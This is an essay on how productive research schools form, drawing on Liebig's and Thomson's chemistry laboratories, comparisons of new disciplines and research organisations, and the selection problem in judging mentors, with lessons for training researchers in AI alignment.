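# How productive research schools form, and what that implies for growing alignment research

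## Research schools, research taste and the alignment field

A research school is a group of established scientists and their advanced students who pursue a shared programme of research at one institution. Historians have applied the term mainly to nineteenth- and twentieth-century laboratories, such as Justus Liebig's chemistry laboratory at Giessen, Germany. Many scientists who later became eminent trained in such groups, and many historians now regard them as a basic unit of modern science. It is less clear how much the schools made their members productive and how much they gathered people who would have done well anywhere.

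Whether research schools create good researchers or mostly attract them matters to any young field that wants to grow, such as AI alignment (research on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend). Alignment has attracted many newcomers in a few years but has few people with long experience to train them. The field should try to build schools if they create good researchers, but otherwise it might do better to spend its effort on recruitment.

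### What counts as a research school

The historian Gerald Geison gave the usual definition of a research school, which Servos (1993) calls "now-canonical" in *Research Schools and Their Histories*. Geison defined research schools as "small groups of mature scientists pursuing a reasonably coherent programme of research" alongside advanced students in the same institution, with everyone in "direct, continuous social and intellectual interaction". By this definition, a professor who lectures to hundreds but supervises no research does not lead a research school, and colleagues who share a corridor but have no common programme do not form one.

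A discipline, such as chemistry or physiology, is far larger. It can hold several schools at once, and these may disagree for generations about which questions and methods are proper. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used the term "invisible college" for an informal network of scientists who work in different places but exchange drafts, meet at conferences and share techniques. He thought such networks formed because a researcher could keep up with the work of only perhaps a hundred others, and that they had largely replaced "the great professor with his entourage of graduate students".

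The sociologist Diana Crane considered groups gathered around an influential teacher important, but she called them "solidarity groups" rather than schools. She used "school" for a group of disciples who accepted their leader's ideas uncritically and rejected outside judgement. She compared such a group to a religious sect, and it might found its own journal to avoid other journals' referees. This older, pejorative sense of "school" differs from Geison's.

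Real groups fit the definition to varying degrees. Servos admits that several of the historians whose essays he introduces had to stretch it, and he thinks the word "class" gives historians at least as much trouble. Alignment groups will also fit the definition loosely. A training programme, meaning a fellowship of weeks or months that pairs newcomers with mentors, may offer close daily contact, but it ends before a student could take much part in a long programme of work.

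### How historians came to approve of schools

Around 1900 scientists often used "school" as a reproach. The English chemist Henry Armstrong complained that Wilhelm Ostwald's school of physical chemistry regarded "all unbelievers as heretics worthy of the stake". August Kekulé, who had studied under Liebig and then learned from three other leading chemists, was proud that he "no longer belonged to any school". Critics granted that schools passed on technique efficiently, but they doubted that a school could encourage imagination and feared that rival schools wasted effort on polemics. Thomas Kuhn still held some of this attitude in 1962, when *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* placed schools in the period before a science matures.

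Servos dates the turn to 1969, when Owen Hannaway reviewed a book on the circle around the French chemist Claude Louis Berthollet. Hannaway argued that the circle was best understood as a master and his pupils, and called it a research school. Within five years Jerome Ravetz, Jack Morrell and Robert Fox had each made the research school a central category in their work. Morrell's 1972 comparison of Liebig with the Scottish chemist Thomas Thomson was the most influential. According to *Schools in Human Sciences*, a survey of how scholars have used the word "school", these historians and their successors used the research school as their unit for studying the rise of laboratory science.

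Servos's reasons for the change have little to do with the schools' output. Kuhn had made the social organisation of science a respectable subject, social history was growing fast, and Morrell had found a way to teach modern science to students who could not follow its technical content. Historians therefore came to approve of research schools largely because the category was useful to them, and only partly because of any discovery about how schools affected scientists. Servos does offer one piece of evidence about that effect. He argues that schooling cannot dull the imagination, because eminent scientists have so often come out of the laboratories of other eminent scientists. The arithmetic of selection below shows a weakness in this argument.

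### A field with few experienced teachers

The phrase "AI alignment" dates from about 2014. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of more than a hundred papers, researchers began publishing in earnest on aligning AI with human values around 2015. Most of their work since then has proposed new techniques or ways to think about the problem.

In a field this young, people can count as experienced after a few years or less. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) recruited ten experienced researchers to judge proposals in AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. They had worked in it for between six months and four years. In an older science, most of them would still be completing a doctorate. Some people have been in the field for longer, but its dedicated organisations employed only hundreds of technical researchers in 2025.

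The gap in experience between a mentor (the senior researcher who trains) and a protégé (the junior researcher who learns) is therefore narrower in alignment than in chemistry. Willing supervisors are not especially scarce. MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its analysis *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. But few mentors have seen many projects through to the end and learned which of their early hopes were mistaken. For the same reason, the field has almost no research lineages, which are chains of teachers and students across generations.

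Alignment researchers also have not agreed on how to do the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study in which one person coded ten alignment papers. The papers acknowledged limitations in prose but rarely set out their uncertainty in a structured form. Worst-case evaluation, which tests a system under the most damaging conditions one can devise, appeared only in a few sub-communities. A study this small cannot establish much, and a larger one is under way. But if the field has not settled on a standard method, newcomers cannot learn one from a textbook and depend more on their teachers' judgement.

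### Research taste and tacit knowledge

Researchers call this judgement taste. *Research Taste*, a short entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson on a forum for alignment researchers, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers "towards productive lines of inquiry". Chris Olah, who works on the inner mechanisms of neural networks, defined it more narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as, roughly, the ability to choose good problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also includes designing experiments and interpreting their results, but excludes implementation, meaning writing code and running the experiments.

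Research taste here means judgement, before the outcome is known, about which problems, methods and results are worth pursuing. The timing matters because anyone can recognise a good problem after somebody has solved it. This definition draws on *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), which follows the mathematician Richard Hamming in treating taste as a judgement that researchers make before they know how an experiment will turn out.

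A dispute over sparse autoencoders shows the kind of decision that requires research taste. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that researchers train to break down a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept a person could understand. By early 2025, much of the interpretability community, which studies the inner workings of AI models, had put a great deal of work into the method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that had not appeared in training. A much simpler tool, a linear classifier trained directly on the model's activity, did almost perfectly. Classifiers that used about twenty autoencoder features handled familiar cases but did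 distinctly worse on the new disguises.

The team stopped giving priority to basic research on the method. Its members called their own experiment disheartening but not enough to justify the change, and they also considered negative results from other groups and the shortage of clear successes. They added that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. The evidence did not settle the decision, so the team relied on judgement.

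Other experienced people have since judged differently. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, describes how the DeepMind team had moved by December 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to a pragmatic approach. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic, from seeking a full understanding of neural networks to safety work that could prove useful within about 18 months. But in October 2026 Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread the evidence that made autoencoders seem necessary. He expects researchers to be able to study a network's own neurons directly, and thinks the prospects for understanding whole networks are much better than he had feared. A student choosing an interpretability thesis topic that autumn would have been betting on one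 of these views years before anyone could say which was right.

A common explanation of how students acquire such judgement is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by working with someone who has it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea well known, and Morrell's account of Liebig drew on it. Servos distrusts it as a full explanation. He warns, crediting his fellow historian Kathryn Olesko, that saying schools succeed because they transmit tacit knowledge may hide what needs explaining. He guesses that laboratory technique is only a small part of what passes from master to student. He puts more weight on guidance about which problems a discipline contains and how they relate, and on the enthusiasm that keeps people going. He allows that a textbook full of its author's personality might convey some of this guidance and enthusiasm. That possibility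 matters for a field short of teachers, since a book can reach far more people than a mentor can supervise.

### Measuring productive researchers

Comparing research schools requires some measure of what their members achieved. The simplest is the number of papers, but this counts a trivial paper the same as a major one and ignores work published in other forms. For example, Smith and colleagues published their results on autoencoders as an informal online post because they did not think the material would make a good paper. A paper count would leave out this post, even though it argued against one of the field's largest investments.

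Citations come closer to measuring influence, but they measure attention. Large fields and fashionable topics generate more of them. If a community puts too much effort into one method, papers on that method will collect citations for as long as the mistake lasts. Citations are also subject to what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, the tendency of famous scientists to receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. This is a particular problem in a study of mentors, because a famous mentor's name on a paper may bring it readers regardless of its quality. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to test research taste in AI models, judged projects by how quickly their papers gained citations, and its developers suspect that this standard is flawed.

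Prizes avoid some of these problems, since a committee has at least considered the quality of the work. But they are very rare and often come decades after the work. A Nobel Prize in a science can go to no more than three people. Past laureates may also nominate candidates, which can give a laureate's protégé an advantage over an equally good scientist from an obscure laboratory. The alignment field is too young for its prizes to be very informative.

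The last common measure is fecundity, the number of protégés a researcher trains over a career. It captures influence that the other measures miss, because a scientist with few papers may have taught much of the next generation. But it doesn't measure what those students learned. It also rises when a field is expanding and funding is easy to get, and records built from doctoral theses can miss anyone who trained in a company.

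A further difficulty for alignment concerns the goal itself. Baig and colleagues point out that much work on misalignment involves forecasting the risks of future systems, and that nobody has a verifiable way to score such work today. A group could do well on all four measures and still contribute little to making AI systems safe.

### The problem of selection

Even with a perfect measure, the students of famous scientists would probably do better than other students, but this would not show that famous scientists teach well. Able students and able mentors tend to find each other, and this selection can look like an effect of mentoring.

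Suppose 100 students begin research in the same year. Twenty are exceptionally able, each with a 50 per cent chance of one day producing a major result. The other 80 each have a 5 per cent chance. Assume that mentors have no effect on these chances. Famous mentors have 20 places and choose their students with reasonable but imperfect skill, so they end up with 12 of the able students and 8 of the others.

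| Mentors | Able students | Other students | Expected major results | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous (20 places) | 12 | 8 | 6.4 | 32% |
| Other (80 places) | 8 | 72 | 7.6 | 9.5% |

The famous mentors' students succeed more than three times as often, and a fifth of the students account for nearly half of the major results. Anyone who looked only at where successful scientists had trained would conclude that the famous laboratories trained them unusually well. Selection can even hide harm. If the famous mentors halved their students' chances, those students would still succeed 16 per cent of the time, well ahead of the rest. This is the weakness in Servos's argument that eminent pupils prove schooling does not harm the imagination.

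Selection also happens openly in alignment. For the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, about 600 applicants to the empirical research streams reached the third stage of admission, and about 394 of them took an optional test of research taste. Fellows who show good taste at the end of such a programme may have had it before they started.

One remedy is matching, which means comparing people who are alike on every recorded trait except the one under study. It can leave differences in traits that nobody recorded. Suppose that 16 of the able students and 16 of the others had top marks, and that famous mentors, who also interviewed their applicants, took 10 of the first group and 4 of the second. Among students with top marks, 37 per cent of those with famous mentors would succeed, against 20 per cent of the rest. Matching on marks narrows the gap but leaves a large part of it, although the mentors in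 this example contribute nothing.

The other remedy is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one group's circumstances and leaves a similar group's unchanged. When the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors in 1933, it did not choose them by how promising their doctoral students were. Comparing those students with others whose professors stayed therefore comes much closer to isolating what a teacher contributes. Many of the dismissed professors emigrated and continued their research abroad, and their arrival changed the fields that received them, which allows a second comparison. The unexpected death of a leading scientist allows a third. Such events mostly provide evidence about what happens when an established researcher leaves or arrives, and less about how to build a school where none existed.

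## Case histories: the laboratories of Liebig and Thomson

Historians have studied how new research schools are founded mainly through case histories. *The Chemist Breeders* (Morrell, 1972) compares Justus Liebig, who began teaching at the small University of Giessen in 1824, with Thomas Thomson, who became professor of chemistry at Glasgow in 1818. They were the first chemistry professors in their countries' universities to launch research schools. Both were ambitious and persistent, and both enlisted students in their own research. Thomson had only four laboratory students in the winter of 1839, whereas by the early 1840s Liebig ran the leading school of chemistry in the world.

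To explain the difference, Morrell drew up a model of the ideal laboratory school of the early nineteenth century and measured both men against it.

### The conditions for a successful school

The model starts with a director whose research programme is too large to finish alone, so students can carry out parts of it under his supervision. His reputation needs to grow with his ambitions. If he has little standing in his subject, people doubt that he can lead a school. If leading figures in his subject discredit his published work, he may lose his credibility altogether.

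The director also needed a regular supply of motivated students, which a university teacher could find more easily than a chemist employed elsewhere. Students came to learn from a master, but also for his contacts, help in finding a post and perhaps a doctorate. Morrell thought they would achieve most in a new or growing field, using experimental techniques that were simple, fast and reliable. They also needed somewhere to publish, ideally a journal the director controlled, because a school that did not publish had only a local reputation and its students lacked the encouragement of seeing their names in print.

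The director needed enough power within his university to run the laboratory as he wished without losing time and confidence in disputes. He also needed charisma to lead his students. Morrell compared the most charismatic directors to prophets leading devoted followers into unexplored country.

The last condition was money from the institution. A laboratory used up materials and apparatus and needed a paid assistant, and at first the director met much of the cost from his salary and his students' fees. Each extra student could therefore cost him money, and a popular director eventually could not afford to take more. He would lose students if he raised his fees, but if the university paid the running costs, he could keep fees low, undercut his rivals and take more students.

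### Why technique matters most to ordinary students

Morrell suggested that the most important effect of good techniques was to let less than brilliant students do and publish competent work. Most members of a large school are students of this kind. A researcher normally has to find a problem worth solving, devise a way to solve it and judge whether to trust the result. In the ideal school, the director's programme supplies the problem, and a proven technique removes much of the need to devise methods and judge results. A careful student can then produce sound results before acquiring much research taste. Morrell called a laboratory that worked this way on a large scale a "knowledge factory".

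His main example is the apparatus for analysing organic compounds that Liebig described in 1830. Chemists wanted to know how much of each element a compound contained. They found the amount of carbon by converting all of it in a weighed sample into carbon dioxide and measuring the gas. Carbon dioxide is 12/44 carbon by weight, so the weight of the gas gives the weight of the carbon. For example, 0.300 grams of glucose yields 0.440 grams of carbon dioxide, which contains 0.120 grams of carbon, so glucose is 40 per cent carbon.

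The hard part was weighing a gas. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius, then Europe's leading analyst, collected the carbon dioxide in a bell jar over mercury, put in a small bulb of potassium hydroxide covered with thin leather, and measured how much weight the bulb gained. This took great manual skill, and before 1830 only a few of the best chemists got accurate results. Liebig passed the gas through a row of five glass bulbs containing potassium hydroxide solution, which absorbed all the gas, and then weighed the bulbs. The two upper bulbs kept any solution from escaping. With practice, any determined student could get reliable results with this apparatus.

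Liebig told Friedrich Wöhler in 1838 that Berzelius had spent 18 months on about 21 analyses, while he and Wöhler had recently done 72 in three months without a failure. That is about twenty times as fast, though Liebig was a rival of Berzelius and was boasting. Liebig's laboratory made about 400 analyses a year. By 1846, fifteen of its students could publish 32 research papers in a single year.

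A simple technique is also easier to write down. Liebig published a guide to organic analysis in 1837, and in the 1840s his pupils Heinrich Will and Remigius Fresenius published manuals of the laboratory's methods, which soon appeared in English. Students still learned a good deal at the bench, but anyone who bought the books could learn much of what Giessen taught.

When more people use a technique, its errors multiply along with its results, so reliability matters more as a school grows. Interpretability researchers had a version of this problem with sparse autoencoders, which many of them adopted before the method's limits became clear. Newcomers to alignment still have no technique they can apply as routinely and confidently as Liebig's students applied his.

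### Liebig at Giessen

Liebig's programme was to isolate, analyse and synthesise organic compounds, a comparatively open field because most of the active chemistry professors in Germany were then working on inorganic compounds. The programme grew partly out of his disappointment with his own teachers. Karl Kastner, whose lectures he followed at Bonn and Erlangen, did not know how to analyse minerals. In Paris, Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac let Liebig work in his laboratory, and Liebig resolved to offer German students regularly what Gay-Lussac could offer only to an occasional visitor. The Grand Duke of Hesse, under strong pressure from the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt, appointed Liebig at Giessen without consulting the professors.

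Some of Liebig's colleagues resented him, and most objected when he admitted students who lacked the usual school-leaving certificate. He won the argument because the university needed students. Its enrolment fell from about 500 to about 300 between 1830 and 1836, while the number registered with Liebig rose from about 10 to about 20. New students went through systematic training, including preparing pure substances from raw materials. Liebig then made them work on their own under his general supervision, and they could earn a doctorate in one to three years. They published in his journal, the *Annalen der Chemie und Pharmacie*.

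The evidence for Liebig's charisma comes largely from people who owed him a great deal. In an 1875 lecture, August Wilhelm Hofmann compared him to a great general whose soldiers loved him even more than they admired him. But thirty years earlier, Liebig had put Hofmann forward to direct the new College of Chemistry in London and had accepted the conditions of appointment on his behalf. The way Liebig's students lived is better evidence. They avoided the usual student amusements, worked at chemistry all day and formed a clan apart from the rest of the university.

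Better funding came late to Liebig's laboratory. For about ten years he and the university split its costs roughly equally, and by 1833 he was threatening to resign and suffering from nervous exhaustion. He then used invitations from Antwerp, St Petersburg and Vienna to get better terms from the Hessian government. It began to pay his assistant in 1835, and in 1839 it gave him a new laboratory and a grant covering the costs of up to fifteen students. His course now cost students £6 14s. for eight or nine months of full-time work, while the College of Chemistry in London would soon charge £25 for tuition alone. By 1843 about 65 students had registered with him.

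Liebig had his apparatus by 1830 but still had only about twenty students in 1836. The school became large after the government paid for it and he could offer the course cheaply. This order of events suggests that technique explains how ordinary students at Giessen could do good research, while state support better explains why there were so many of them.

### Thomson at Glasgow

Thomson was 45 when he opened his laboratory in 1818, and he was already well known in Europe for writing a standard textbook. He had given the first printed account of John Dalton's atomic theory, and he wanted to find stronger experimental evidence for it. He also hoped to confirm William Prout's hypothesis that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Students helped from the start, and between 1819 and 1824 they determined the composition of more than a quarter of the salts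 he was studying.

Thomson published the results in a book in 1825. He wrote that for five years he had spent all the time his duties left him on the experiments. That same year, his friend Rainy showed that Thomson's measurements of gas densities were inaccurate. Two years later, Berzelius criticized the book for leaving out necessary detail and concluded that Thomson had done many of its fundamental experiments at his writing desk. Thomson denied inventing anything, but most European chemists sided with Berzelius, and later measurements in Britain confirmed that Thomson's results were unreliable.

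One of Thomson's methods shows how the errors arose. He mixed solutions of two salts, such as zinc sulphate and barium chloride, which react to form a solid. He varied the amount of one until the clear liquid above the solid no longer reacted with either salt, and took those amounts as the exact quantities that combine. But he ignored the fact that the solid also absorbs some of the dissolved material, so a student who followed the method faithfully would repeat the mistake.

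Prout's hypothesis, as Thomson understood it, was also wrong, since chlorine, for example, has an atomic weight of about 35.5. Morrell does not list a true central idea among his conditions for success. Thomson's students were collecting evidence for a conclusion he had already reached, whereas Liebig's programme depended less on any one idea, because a correct analysis of a new compound remained useful whichever theory was later accepted.

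After 1825 Thomson turned to the analysis of minerals, where he competed with Berzelius, several of Berzelius's former pupils and other skilled analysts. In 1836 he published analyses of hundreds of minerals, including about fifty new species, but few chemists took notice. The school nearly disintegrated after 1836, which Morrell blames on Thomson's failure to devise techniques that his students could apply routinely.

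Thomson's students also had less reason to stay. Glasgow offered no research degree in the physical sciences, and he placed very few of his pupils in important academic posts. He published most of their results in books with himself as sole author, though he acknowledged their contributions. He lost his regular outlet when *Annals of Philosophy* closed in 1826, and over the next nine years he spread 19 papers across nine journals. He was brusque and quick-tempered. He put much of his energy into university politics, and in the spring of 1826 alone he spent about 130 hours examining medical candidates.

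By the 1830s Thomson was sending his better students to Liebig at Giessen, and at least six of his pupils studied there. One was his own son, whom Liebig considered one of his most promising pupils. Thomson's successor at Glasgow had also trained under Liebig. Morrell concludes that Thomson's laboratory gave future academic chemists their early training but never completed it.

### What the comparison can show

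The table gives some of Morrell's figures for the two schools, with florins converted to sterling at his rate.

| | Liebig at Giessen | Thomson at Glasgow |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the whole university, about 1830 | about 500 | about 1,000 |
| Director's age on getting a new laboratory building | 36 (in 1839) | 58 (in 1831) |
| Annual grant for laboratory expenses | £130 from 1839 | none |
| Director's salary | £275 from 1841 | £50 until 1840, then £200 |
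| Laboratory students | about 65 in 1843 | 4 in 1839–40 |

Thomson's school failed even though he had a large programme, a reputation at the outset, low fees and a supply of students. His university also gave him a new building that cost about three times as much as the one Liebig received eight years later. A founder who supplies only these things therefore can't be sure of success.

The comparison cannot show which of the missing conditions mattered. The schools differed in at least seven of them: reputation, field, technique, access to journals, power, charisma and annual funding. Any one or any combination of these would fit the outcome, which leaves 127 possible explanations. Differences in the directors' ages and the local economies add further possibilities.

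The timing of events within each case provides somewhat better evidence, and at Glasgow it gives less reason to emphasize technique. Thomson's lecture class, which medical students had to attend to graduate, fell from 190 students in 1833–34 to 50 in 1839–40. Poor techniques for mineral analysis are unlikely to have kept medical students away. Morrell himself mentions the decline of the medical school, an economic depression from 1837, the sudden death of Thomson's wife, and competition from Thomas Graham, a former pupil of Thomson's who was teaching nearby. The laboratory might have shrunk in those years even if Thomson's methods had been excellent.

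The two schools also affected each other. Some of the people who did well at Giessen had learned mineral analysis at Glasgow, so Liebig received students whom another teacher had already selected and partly trained. A comparison that treats the schools as independent therefore credits Giessen with some of Glasgow's work. According to Servos, Geison made a related point in his 1981 review of the literature on research schools, that historians cannot entirely separate the study of schools from the study of their members and the wider networks through which those members interact.

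The verdict also depends on how success is measured, because a count of professors or papers misses Thomson's contribution to the chemical industry, which many of his pupils entered. Alexander Harvey, his assistant for four years, managed two large works and then founded his own dyeing firm, and he attributed his success to Thomson's training. In 1838 Liebig himself credited Thomson and Graham with the chemical factories that surrounded Glasgow.

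### The revised story of Giessen

For a long time, historians treated Giessen as the place where university laboratory teaching began. Merz (1906), in his history of nineteenth-century thought, described the founding of the first university chemical laboratories and thought Giessen's had probably been the most influential. Morrell corrected part of this account. The École Polytechnique in Paris offered laboratory instruction in chemistry from 1795, and Friedrich Stromeyer taught practical chemistry at Göttingen from 1810. Liebig stood out for training students systematically and in large numbers.

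Other scholars have looked for causes beyond Liebig. *Origins and Spread of the 'Giessen Model' in University Science* (2023) traces this work to 1960, when the sociologists Joseph Ben-David and Avraham Zloczower attributed the rise of German science to competition for professors among many separate universities. Between 1971 and 1982 the historian R. Steven Turner added the interests of the German states and a new ideal of the professor as researcher as causes. Liebig's career fits both accounts, since he could not have raised his budget without rival offers and a government that wanted to keep him.

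The same chapter argues that three features of organic chemistry made it unusually suitable for a research school. The first was Liebig's apparatus. The second was the discovery of isomers, compounds that contain the same elements in the same proportions but have different properties. Chemists had to explain how these compounds differed, which gave them many new problems to work on. The third was the use of "paper tools", chemical formulas that chemists could rearrange on paper to work out what might happen in a reaction. If this argument is right, the Giessen pattern may transfer poorly to fields that lack equivalents. That is a serious worry for alignment, where researchers often cannot check an answer as a chemist could check an analysis.

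The students' role in creating Liebig's school is also the subject of a 2008 article by Catherine Jackson, listed in IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science. Morrell's account centres on the director, but it too contains evidence of such a role. He writes that Liebig had to standardise his techniques and preliminary training because the number of students was growing. Two of those students then wrote the manuals that carried the laboratory's methods abroad. Part of the system therefore arose in response to crowding rather than from a plan Liebig made in advance.

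Giessen's influence abroad is well documented. By 1865, according to Christoph Meinel, who chaired a German commission on historical sites in chemistry, Liebig's students had filled almost all the newly created chemistry professorships at British universities, colleges and teaching hospitals (quoted in ChemistryViews). Meinel was speaking at an award ceremony for the Giessen laboratory, but the claim would be impressive even with some allowance for the occasion. Liebig also actively found posts for his pupils, so the appointments reflect both his influence over hiring and the quality of his training, which are difficult to separate.

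### The weakness of reasoning from chosen cases

Morrell admitted that his model tended to idealise Liebig's success and that Thomson was bound to do badly in the comparison. He had derived the model's conditions largely from Giessen, so the fact that Giessen met them does not test the model. A proper test would apply the conditions to schools he had not used to derive them, including unsuccessful ones.

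Unsuccessful schools are hard to find because they leave fewer records and attract fewer historians. Even some sizeable institutions are obscure. Homburg, in *The Teaching of Chemistry at the German Polytechnic Schools, 1803-1860*, writes that the existing literature gives hardly any clear picture of how these polytechnics taught chemistry in the first half of the century. Some of their teachers may have had good techniques, low fees and devoted pupils but founded nothing that lasted. If there were many such teachers, these conditions predict success much less well than Liebig's case suggests.

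Present-day writers on research organisation face the same difficulty. *ingredients for creating disruptive research teams*, a post on an effective altruism forum, asks why some teams have an outsized impact. Studying only famous teams would show which traits they share, but not how many forgotten teams had the same traits.

Historians may also disagree about which schools failed. Morrell put Jean-Baptiste Dumas, the leading organic chemist in Paris, among the French chemists who did not establish an institutionalised research school. But Leo Klosterman, in a 1985 study indexed on PhilArchive, described a laboratory school of about thirty students around Dumas, several of whom influenced the development of chemistry. The answer depends largely on whether a school must outlast its founder's personal efforts to count as one. Giessen's prominence also depended heavily on Liebig's presence. According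 to JCE Software's *Justus Liebig (1803-1873)*, his influence declined after he gave up laboratory teaching in 1852.

Servos warns that a factor that helps one research school may harm another in a different setting. Nancy Slack's 2003 comparison of three biology groups at Yale supports him. All three did innovative work over a long period and opened new subfields, but only the embryologist Ross Harrison's was a research school of the classic kind. Grace Pickford's endocrinology group succeeded although she had little power in the university. The ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson and his students were extremely productive without a single focus or a common set of research tools. Shared techniques may be the best way to make many ordinary students productive, but Hutchinson's group shows that a research group can succeed without them.

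## Comparisons of new disciplines and research organisations

Liebig's laboratory grew large only after the Hessian government began to pay for it, but one case is not enough to tell whether new fields generally depend on such support. Some sociologists and historians have therefore compared several countries, universities or research groups. Most of their comparisons include places where a new field grew slowly or where great discoveries were rare.

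### Experimental psychology in Germany and elsewhere

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, asked why experimental psychology grew into a discipline in late nineteenth-century Germany, when scholars in France and Britain knew much the same ideas. They traced who had taught whom. They called a psychologist a founder if he trained other psychologists but no psychologist had trained him, and a follower if a psychologist had trained him. They classed scientists such as Hermann von Helmholtz, who studied sensation but trained no psychologists, as forerunners. In Germany, the founders' students went on to train students of their own. Britain and France had able founders with few followers. Many of the first American psychologists had learned the subject from Germans.

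Ben-David and Collins based their explanation on career openings. German universities had created many chairs of physiology in the middle of the century and filled them with fairly young men, so by about 1870 the next generation had poor prospects. Philosophy offered more openings but had less scientific prestige. A physiologist who moved into philosophy could get a chair and keep his standing as a scientist by applying laboratory methods to philosophers' questions about the mind. They called this "role hybridization", and argued that French and British scholars did not face the same combination of pressures.

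Wilhelm Wundt is their main example. In 1871 Heidelberg passed him over as Helmholtz's successor in physiology. He took a chair of philosophy at Zürich in 1874 and another at Leipzig in 1875, where he founded the first psychological laboratory in 1879. He eventually supervised 186 doctoral dissertations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*. But Wundt had lectured on psychology since 1862, published a book on the human and animal mind in 1863, and begun publishing his main work on physiological psychology in 1873, all before he had a chair of philosophy. The shortage of physiology chairs therefore cannot explain why he took up psychology, although it may explain why he did so from a position where he could train students in it.

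Mitchell Ash (1980), in *Academic Politics in the History of Science*, doubted that the explanation applied to anyone except Wundt and questioned the claim that Wundt's laboratory had marked the discipline's "take-off into sustained growth". Wundt trained psychologists faster than German universities hired them. Of the seventeen assistants he had employed by 1909, five ended up teaching at Leipzig and four abroad, but only three obtained permanent positions at other German-speaking universities. The other five apparently left psychology. The thirteen scholars whom Ben-David and Collins listed as having qualified for university teaching under Wundt did somewhat better, since six of them found positions elsewhere in Germany.

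The comparison also depends on what counts as a discipline. *The emergence of psychology*, a chapter on the British case, argues that historians' usual criteria of professorships, journals and professional societies do not fit Britain. Experimental psychology separated from philosophy more slowly there than in Germany or the United States, but counting professors and their students makes any country that organised its research differently look backward. With one discipline and a handful of countries, it is also hard to separate the effect of career openings from the effects of the many other differences between German and British universities.

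### New fields in German and American universities

Two more recent fields allow a comparison of many more institutions. *Institutional Context and Growth of New Research Fields* (Jappe and Heinze, 2016) covers what happened after two discoveries that later won Nobel Prizes. In 1982, at an IBM laboratory in Switzerland, Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer developed the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms on a surface. In 1985, Harold Kroto, Richard Smalley and Robert Curl discovered buckminsterfullerenes, molecules in which carbon atoms form a closed cage.

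Jappe and Heinze measured how quickly state universities began research on each discovery. They dated a university's start to the first five-year period in which its scientists published at least five papers citing the original work. They left out private universities, such as Stanford, because private universities play little part in German science.

| | American state universities | German state universities |
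|---|---|---|
| Universities compared | 155 | 82 |
| Began research on the microscope | 25 | 14 |
| Did so within five years | 4 | 2 |
| Began research on fullerenes | 40 | 21 |
| Did so within five years | 6 | 0 |

Similar shares of American and German universities eventually entered each field, about one in six for the microscope and one in four for fullerenes. But most of the universities that joined in the second five years after the discovery were American, while most of the German universities that entered did so more than ten years after it. The contrast was sharper for fullerenes. For the microscope, almost the same proportion of universities in each country were among the earliest to enter, four out of 25 and two out of 14.

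To explain the delay, Jappe and Heinze compared the University of California with Bavaria's state universities. In the mid-1980s professors made up about 45 per cent of the scientific staff in California and 22 per cent in Bavaria. By the late 2000s the figures were 40 and 12 per cent. The share matters because professors can decide to change research topic, whereas junior staff normally need permission. A university with many professors therefore has more people who can act on a discovery. It also hires professors more often, and the new ones bring new topics with them. California also had more grant money, worth about half as much as its basic funding around 1980, compared with 8 per cent in Bavaria.

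These staffing patterns were in place before either discovery, so the rapid uptake did not cause them. Something other than staffing could still have caused the uptake. The two systems differed in every feature that Jappe and Heinze considered, and two systems are too few to separate the effects of those features. The Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich was among the earliest to take up the microscope despite having few professors, and Jappe and Heinze connect this with Binnig's arrival there in 1987. The comparison also leaves out the Max Planck institutes, which did part of Germany's research. In 1990 a group that included Wolfgang Krätschmer of the Max Planck Institute for Nuclear Physics in Heidelberg published the method for making fullerenes in quantity that the Californian chemists then adopted.

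Speed is also a limited measure of success. It suits fields that begin with a discovery that has a clear date and is widely recognised as important. Alignment has no such starting point, and a university that had hurried into sparse autoencoders would have scored well for speed regardless of how useful the method turned out to be.

### Organisations that made repeated discoveries

The historian J. Rogers Hollingsworth compared organisations by their own discoveries. In *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (2002), he defined a major discovery in biomedicine as a finding or process that "leads to a new way of thinking about one or more important problems" and is useful to scientists in many fields. A discovery could be an idea, a method or an instrument, and many small advances might lead up to it.

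He applied this definition mostly by using prizes, counting discoveries that won a Nobel Prize, the Royal Society's Copley Medal or one of three other awards. For the years before 1940 he could also use the Nobel archives, so he added discoveries that the committees had shortlisted or that had received ten nominations in any three years. He then credited each discovery to every organisation where a scientist had done work directly associated with it.

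His team did case studies of about 200 organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. They also studied a control group of highly regarded organisations whose scientists had rarely made a major discovery. Only 28 of the 128 organisations in the American part of the work had made two or more major discoveries in the first half of the century, according to Heinze, Shapira and colleagues (2009), in *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research*.

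Hollingsworth linked organisations' repeated success to the freedom to make appointments and start new lines of work without deferring to outside authorities or to the norms of a discipline. The successful organisations could change direction quickly and had a moderate diversity of fields, with real expertise in each. Their scientists met often, in journal clubs or over meals. Their leaders saw where science was moving, could raise money, and criticised work rigorously while encouraging people to take risks.

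He thought that growth tended to undermine these conditions. As an organisation adds fields, it usually becomes larger and divides into more units, which have less contact with each other. Administrators add rules to coordinate them. Eventually no single leader can understand all the work well enough to integrate it. Diversity therefore helps only while people from different fields still talk to one another.

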